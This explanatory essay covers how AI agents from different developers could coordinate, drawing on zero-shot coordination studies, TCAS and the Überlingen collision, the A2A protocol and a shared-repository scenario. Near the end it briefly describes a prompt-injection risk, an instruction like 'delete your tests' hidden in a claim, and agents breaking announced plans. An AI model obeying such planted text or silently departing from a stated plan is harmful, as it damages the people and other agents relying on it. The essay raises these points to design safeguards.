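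Separately trained drivers don't always clash. *Nocturne* (2022) mixed simulated drivers from different training runs and found no sign of incompatible conventions. The paper warned that such conflicts might emerge as agents became more capable, since its drivers still often failed in scenes that required interaction. The kitchen results of Chirra and colleagues support this warning, because the more capable models developed more specialised codes when their only aim was to work with a copy of themselves.

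### Whether shared training data settles the choice

Language models from different developers learn from much of the same human writing, so they might already share enough conventions to coordinate. In the driving study, the two untrained copies of GPT-3.5 nearly always cleared the road. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) reports similar agreement when copies of a model had to decide independently which agent should get a disputed goal. For five of the seven models, the copies agreed on more than 90 per cent of conflicts at the first attempt, and the best model reached 99 per cent.

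But copies of an agent also share habits that a stranger may lack, and these habits help only if the agents need to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) distinguishes games in which agents must match each other's actions from games in which they must take different roles. In the second kind, two identical agents that both decide to go first will get in each other's way.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions where the aim is to give the same answer as someone else. For example, people asked to choose the same number from 1 to 100 often pick 1, 50 or 100. The researchers measured how likely two respondents were to agree. When told to coordinate, a group of seven models matched people on one set of 14 questions but did clearly worse on another, where cultural knowledge mattered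 more. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer brought them up to or above the human level. More reasoning didn't help. One model often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

Models that often agree with each other may still disagree with people, since they could all converge on an answer that few people would choose.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, give the strongest evidence that shared data can leave the choice open. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can signal for free by leaving a light on or off, or she can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as she intends, signalling is worth

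10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so signalling is better only if p exceeds three quarters. A stranger has no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so p is one half and signalling is worth zero points on average. Alice should therefore remove the wall.

In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used "on" for cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed dog. Programs written by the models clashed for similar reasons. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", then paired the words in that order, so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Both codes come from familiar human conventions. An agent working in German might reverse the first code, because *Hund* (dog) comes before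 *Katze* (cat) in the alphabet.

GPT-5.2 did worse when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. It usually turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

Most of these tests used models older than those in the kitchen study, but newer models don't reliably avoid the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 removed it more often when it reasoned longer.

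The difference between the tasks probably explains more of the disagreement between the two studies. In the kitchen, each program can watch its partner, notice that a convention has failed and try another. Alice and Bob can't, because Alice sends only one signal and Bob makes only one guess. Two cars with an ambulance behind them, or two ships at close range, are more like Alice and Bob.

A general instruction can also help. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any code that could be swapped for an equivalent one, the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures for GPT-5.2 in five of nine games, but it made the partners too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention as they played.

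Shared training data is therefore most useful when one choice stands out to everyone, or when partners have time to adjust. Agents can't rely on it to choose between two familiar conventions, because they may know both without knowing which one a partner is using. Nineteenth-century ship masters had the same problem on rivers whose local customs they didn't know.

The Hanabi results of Chirra and colleagues support this distinction. The four models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the available points when asked to recall the conventions that the bot Will-Hanabi follows. But Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored only 14.87 with the bot when the instructions didn't mention those conventions. With a written description, the programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot gets with itself. Some of the gain may have come from the worked examples in the description, since the models were worse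 at applying the conventions than at recalling them.

The written conventions did not help with every partner. With bots trained on records of human games, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.34 without them and 18.17 with them. Chirra and colleagues got better results by training a neural network through self-play and rewarding it for matching the moves of a program that followed the conventions. The best version of the network scored 21.97 with Will-Hanabi and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games. No people played in these games, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as evidence that the agents would coordinate safely with people in the real world.

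## What AI agents need in order to coordinate with strangers

Since the early 1990s, airliners have carried collision-avoidance systems that coordinate with strangers. When two of these systems detect a possible collision, one announces whether it will direct its aircraft up or down, and the other must choose the opposite direction, without either learning how the other usually behaves. AI agents can also message each other, but current messaging standards include no such announcement.

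### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, works independently of air traffic control. It finds other aircraft by querying their transponders, radio units that reply with the aircraft's altitude. Its first alert, a traffic advisory, only prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

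EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, explains how two units avoid giving the same advice. Suppose aircraft A's unit detects the threat first:

1. A's unit checks for a message from B's unit. There is none, so it chooses the direction that best fits the geometry, say a climb.
2. It sends B's unit a restriction, such as "do not pass above", and repeats it at least once a second.
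3. When B's unit detects the threat, it finds the restriction and must choose a descent.
4. Each unit decides for itself how fast its aircraft should climb or descend.

B's unit doesn't reply to the restriction. EUROCONTROL notes that "coordination", the usual word for this process, is misleading because the units announce their intentions without negotiating. A typical advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Once the aircraft reach that rate in opposite directions, they gain 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 20 seconds, whereas they would gain none if both climbed.

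Occasionally both units detect the threat at the same moment and both select a climb. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the unit with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. The address has no bearing on safety, so this rule is as arbitrary as the one that ships turn to starboard. But the two aircraft have different addresses and each unit has both, so even identical programs with identical evidence end up with different roles.

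The restriction binds the other unit but not the pilots. EUROCONTROL checked radar recordings and found that crews were correctly following only 55 per cent of initial advisories eight seconds after they appeared. The rest responded too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all. If a crew ignores its advisory, the other aircraft can be worse protected than if the crew's own aircraft had carried no TCAS, because the crew's unit has already restricted the other unit's choice of advisory.

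### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS units collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. A Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were flying at 36,000 feet under a controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report:

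| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begin to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the pilot begins two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't take it in |
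| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, though either source of advice would have worked alone. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' finding that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

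The crews had learned different priorities. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator had based its training on an FAA circular that clearly described how to respond to an advisory. The international rules didn't settle which to follow, because one document let pilots use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's copilot twice pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The first time, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

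The same conflict had nearly caused a worse accident in Japan 17 months earlier. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend, against the advice of their TCAS, towards a DC-10 that was descending on the advice of its own TCAS. Violent last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft.

### What changed afterwards

According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. If the advisory takes them off their cleared path, they report "TCAS RA", and the controller must then not try to change their flight path. In some countries, advisories are also sent automatically to controllers' screens.

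TCAS's priority over controllers only weakly supports letting AI agents overrule people in general. It applies only in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision, when TCAS's advice is already compatible with the other aircraft's and the controller may not know about it. More broadly, everyone involved needs to know the same order of priority before instructions conflict.

The software changed too. At Überlingen, TCAS could reverse its advice only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost together, so they never met that condition. The next version, 7.1, detects this situation. It tells the crew who are following its advice to reverse, and changes the other crew's advice to match what they are already doing. It waits at least ten seconds after the first advisory to give pilots time to respond, and doesn't reverse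 in the last four seconds. At Überlingen, those limits would have left about 22 seconds to reverse.

TCAS chooses its advice using fixed rules written by engineers. For its successor, ACAS X, designers assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, including collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals of earlier advice. A computer then calculated in advance which action had the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a table. In flight, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, estimates the probable positions and speeds of both aircraft about once a second and looks up the best action in the table.

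In European simulations reported by EUROCONTROL, ACAS Xa improved safety over version 7.1 by 16 to 24 per cent when pilots followed its advice, and by about 47 per cent when one pilot didn't. It also issued about 60 per cent fewer resolution advisories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets airlines use either system and exempts unmanned aircraft from carrying one. EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide lists the drone version of ACAS X as not yet approved in Europe.

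ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* describes ACAS Xa and TCAS as fully interoperable, even though they reach their decisions differently. An ACAS Xa unit needs only the TCAS unit's choice of up or down, not the reasoning behind it. AI agents from different companies could likewise keep their own models and planning methods if they shared a few messages and a way to break ties.

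### What agents can tell each other today

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. *A2A Protocol Technical Update* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that rival frameworks from IBM and Cisco have integrated it. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, as Agent News Watch's *A2A Protocol v1.0.0 Lands* (2026) reported.

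The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes four basic objects in A2A. An Agent Card identifies an agent and lists its abilities, address and login method. A task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is the finished product. By design, an agent does not see its partner's model or internal plan. This protects trade secrets and lets very different agents connect, as intended in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, but it also hides what an agent is about to do.

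| What another agent may need to know | What A2A 1.0 provides |
|---|---|
| Who are you, and what can you do? | Agent Card |
| How far have you got? | Task state |
| Which of us goes first? | No standard field |
| Will you keep to your plan? | No standard field |
| What else will your work change? | No standard field |
| What should I do if I'm unsure? | A state for requesting input, but no general rule |

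*A2A Protocol v1.0* lists eight task states, including "working", "input-required" and "failed". Like AIS on a ship, they mostly describe the present. An agent can write "I will rename this function next" in a message, but the protocol doesn't commit it to doing so. MCP lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or possibly destructive, but other agents don't learn from that label when someone is about to use the tool.

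A2A also assumes that one agent is doing a task for the other. Two agents working for different people may share no task, and so have no reason to exchange messages until their work conflicts.

Methods for identifying agents have improved more than methods for communicating their intentions. Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol added signed Agent Cards, which let an agent verify that a card came from the internet domain it names. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, stresses that operators still have to decide which cards to trust and what each caller may do. A card also needn't distinguish between copies of the same agent. Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving individual instances, such as a single chat session, identifiers linked to information about the system.

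Disclosure rules mainly protect people. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's narrower bot law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law requires an agent to disclose what it will do next.

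### Three parties in one repository

Suppose an online shop keeps its payment code in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Agent A, from one company, has to rename the function `charge` to `charge_card` in the 40 files that use it. Agent B, from another company, is adding monthly subscriptions in a new file that calls `charge`. Priya, an employee, is fixing a rounding error in `charge` itself. Each of them works on a branch, a separate line of changes, and later merges it into the shared code.

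Git, the usual software for merging code, reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines differently. It won't warn A and B, because B's file is new. Both branches pass their tests and merge without a conflict, but the combined program calls a function that no longer exists, so subscriptions fail. Two ships that turn towards the same side can collide for a similar reason, because each turn would have been safe if the other ship had held its course.

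### Roles that everyone can check

The company that hosts the repository could keep a public list of claims. Before starting work, each party would register the functions it plans to change or rely on, and later claimants would adapt to earlier ones. If A claims `charge` at 10:00 and B claims it at 10:02, both can see that B must give way, so B writes its file with the new name. The host would record claims in a single order to prevent ties.

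An agent's opinion of its own urgency would be a poor basis for priority, because others can't check it. For the same reason, the UK Supreme Court rejected a test based on a ship's private intention in the *Ever Smart* case.

Priya needs an exception to first come, first served, because she may take an hour over a change that A could make in a minute. At sea, power-driven vessels keep clear of those that have more trouble manoeuvring, and both agents could similarly give way to her even if she registers last. The host would then need a reliable way to tell people's accounts from agents' accounts, since otherwise an agent could claim a person's priority.

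### Holding to an announced plan

B's adaptation works only if A keeps the name it announced. If A switches to `charge_payment` halfway through, B's file breaks again, even if the new name is clearer. A should not change anything that others may rely on, such as the function's name, inputs and results, but it can still change how the function works internally.

A's user may also change their mind and tell A to keep the old name. A should obey, but it should first publicly withdraw its claim and then register a new one behind B's. This keeps the person in control and gives B a chance to adjust. Losing its place when it changes plans also discourages an agent from claiming functions before it knows what it wants to do.

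### Acting early and unmistakably

B should show that it is giving way before it has written much code. It could update its claim and publish a short first version that already calls `charge_card`. A can then check B's code as well as its claim.

How early an agent should act depends on the slowest party. A could rename the function everywhere and merge the change before Priya reads its claim. If she checks her notifications every half-hour, A should wait at least that long before merging anything that affects her work.

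Wording matters too. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly, and some did the opposite. EUROCONTROL cites a study that found 15 such mistakes in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 uses "Level off, level off" instead. Levelling off is sometimes more than the situation requires, but pilots are less likely to misunderstand the instruction. In the repository, "Update payments" is a similarly poor description of B's change, and "Calls `charge_card`; does not use `charge`" is much better.

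### Doubt and the cautious default

Suppose A's branch still contains both names after 20 minutes. B can't tell whether A means to keep the old name or hasn't finished. B should be able to send a standard signal of doubt, naming the function and asking whether `charge` will exist after the merge. This would be more useful than a ship's five short blasts, which don't identify the problem. A would have to answer before merging.

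Agents need to be able to signal doubt often without disrupting the work. Crews on short- and medium-haul airliners get roughly 215 traffic advisories for every resolution advisory, and they must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone. A doubt signal should likewise make the other party check its plan without forcing it to change the plan.

If A doesn't answer, B should assume the old name will disappear, just as a ship's crew unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume there is one. B could postpone its merge, an option a large ship at close range doesn't have. But if A is also waiting for B, neither will finish. A better default is an action that works whatever the other party does. B could write its file to work with either name, or A could keep `charge` for a month as a second name for `charge_card`.

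The host can also test the branches together before it accepts either, which would catch the missing function if the tests ran the subscription code. But if the rounding error is overcharging customers, holding up Priya's fix is the less cautious choice, so the default should be to let it through and delay the agents' work.

### Release when the other party fails

If A claimed `charge` and then crashed, B would keep giving way unless a rule released the claim. The host could let A's claim lapse after A has made no progress for 30 minutes and B has then posted a warning and waited five more minutes. Rule 17 gives no exact time for a stand-on vessel to act, but the host can set one because everyone can read the same clock. The right limit would vary with the task, and a person's claim should last longer than an agent's, since Priya may only have gone to lunch.

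Progress should mean something others can see, such as new changes to the code, because an agent stuck in a loop could report the A2A state "working" all day. B should also choose a change that will still work if A comes back, for the same reason that a stand-on vessel avoids turning to port for a ship on its port side.

### A record for assigning fault

If subscriptions still fail, the shop needs to know whose mistake it was. Git records every committed change, but the sender can type any name as the author, and Git doesn't record abandoned plans. The host should therefore log claims, withdrawals, doubt signals and replies, along with the identity of each agent and its owner, and what each agent had read. B was at fault if it called `charge` despite having seen A's claim, and A was at fault if it changed the name without notice.

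An investigator could then identify defectors with the same test used for multi-vessel encounters, by asking whether an agent had a better option under the public rules given what the others did. The BFU could reconstruct the Überlingen collision almost second by second from flight recorders, TCAS data, radio recordings and radar, but it still asked ICAO to require microphones at controllers' workstations because those sources didn't capture background conversation there.

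### Where the comparison with ships fails

Unlike a ship, an agent can be copied, and a company can start a thousand copies in seconds. If every copy could make its own claims, the company could take first place in the queue for every function. Limits on claims should therefore apply to owners, which requires identifiers that link each copy to its owner. Enough copies could also change a convention that other agents follow. In the simple naming-game model of how conventions form, a committed minority of about one in six was enough to change the convention.

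Agents can also react to each other hundreds of times before a person notices. If A keeps restoring the new name and B keeps restoring the old one, they could fill the history with useless changes in minutes. Large ships turn too slowly to need a rule against this, but aircraft systems need one. According to the FAA, TCAS II allows only one reversal per coordinated encounter in response to changes in the aircraft's flight paths. A host could set a similar limit and refer the dispute to a person once the agents reach it.

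Most crews want to avoid a collision, whereas an agent's owner may profit from obstructing a competitor. An attacker could also hide an instruction such as "delete your tests" in a claim, and a language model reading it might obey. A signed Agent Card doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker can sign a card for a domain they own. Claims should therefore consist mostly of fixed fields that ordinary software can check.

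ACAS Xa uses another aircraft's broadcast position for resolution advisories only while its own interrogations of that aircraft's transponder confirm the position. This works because both aircraft are in the same airspace. A ship's crew can make a similar check by taking a compass bearing. Agents often have nothing comparable to measure. Two of them can conflict through a shared budget or a customer's inbox that neither mentioned in its claim, with no equivalent of a steady bearing to reveal the risk. The repository is an easy case because every change goes through one host, whereas agents that bargain by email for different owners have no such host.

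An agent's stated intentions are also less reliable than a ship's movements. A ship's large turn is hard to fake, but agent A can promise to leave a function alone and change it a second later. It may do this without intending to deceive, since a language model doesn't always carry out the plan it has written.

Software has one advantage here, because the host can block an agent from changing any function it hasn't claimed. A's claim then limits what A can do, whereas TCAS can't restrict pilots this way. But the host controls only the repository, so if B's new code charges customers twice, the host can remove the code but someone else will have to refund them.
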